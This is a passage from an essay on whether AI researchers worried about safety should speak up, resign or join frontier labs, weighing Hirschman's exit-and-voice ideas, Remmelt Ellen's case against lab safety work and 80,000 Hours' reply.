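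Making it harder to leave might encourage people to speak up, though it also weakens their threat to leave. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to noncompete agreements, which keep them out of rival labs for six to twelve months on full pay. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tests this prediction with tweets to US airlines. Frontier AI is also concentrated, but its few companies compete so fiercely for researchers that the best ones can easily leave.

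Speaking up can be easier than leaving. Hirschman at first assumed that complaining took effort and leaving usually didn't, but the American protests of 1970 over Cambodia and the Kent State shootings made him reconsider. For most people, signing the July 2026 letter alongside more than a thousand colleagues was probably easier than changing jobs.

When researchers leave a lab publicly, they can replace some of the pressure they exerted inside it with pressure from outside. This works best when they have seen something outsiders haven't, when colleagues confirm it, and when somebody outside can act on it. Coxon's resignation, which included a call for other researchers to speak out, met the first two conditions and came while Congress was under pressure to regulate AI. The public learned nothing about the danger from Jumper's move. Even a well-timed resignation ends the researcher's access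 to the lab's unreleased models.

### Should worried researchers join?

The case for joining a lab is that it will fill the job anyway. One reply to a forum post argues that the next candidate would probably be less skilled and less concerned about safety, and that colleagues' beliefs converge over time. On this view, even work on making models more capable may be worth doing. An engineer who builds the models sees more of what the lab is doing, and colleagues can't dismiss her fears as part of her job, the way they might dismiss a safety researcher's. Staff can also influence hiring and choose what to test.

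In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety work at a lab also speeds up AI, because methods for aligning and inspecting models make them easier to sell, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. He adds that managers can reassign safety researchers to work they never agreed to do, and that employing them helps a lab look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers. He also thinks safety researchers can't feasibly contain models that other engineers keep making more complex.

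A staff member of the careers organization 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab, even in a role outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. 80,000 Hours also advises them to take great care before joining an organization that might do enormous harm. Ellen objects that many people will click on a job listing without reading the advice.

He also argues that the question should be treated as a community's choice rather than one person's. Labs can replace a single researcher who refuses a job, but if a whole community refused and explained why, the labs would lose a source of talented recruits and some of their respectability. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone is replaceable, but it depends on many people acting together, which the labs' pay makes difficult.

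A researcher who is easy to replace speeds up the race less, but she also has less power over her employer. Suppose a worried researcher takes a job that would otherwise go to an unworried one who is 90% as productive. Only a tenth of her work is additional, and she raises the average estimate at a lab of fifty by 0.56 points. At a lab of 5,000, she raises it by less than 0.01 points, so to have much influence there she would need to be hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, repeats one expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Such people have real power over their employers, but their work also speeds up the race the most because they are so hard to replace.

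The case for joining a lab is therefore strongest for people who can influence its decisions without adding much to its speed, such as those who test models before release. Anthropic already has many worried researchers, so one more may change little there, while a less worried lab could be close to the point where a few more would make it hold back. But that lab may also be the least willing to listen, and a researcher who joined would have to be ready to leave publicly if it didn't.
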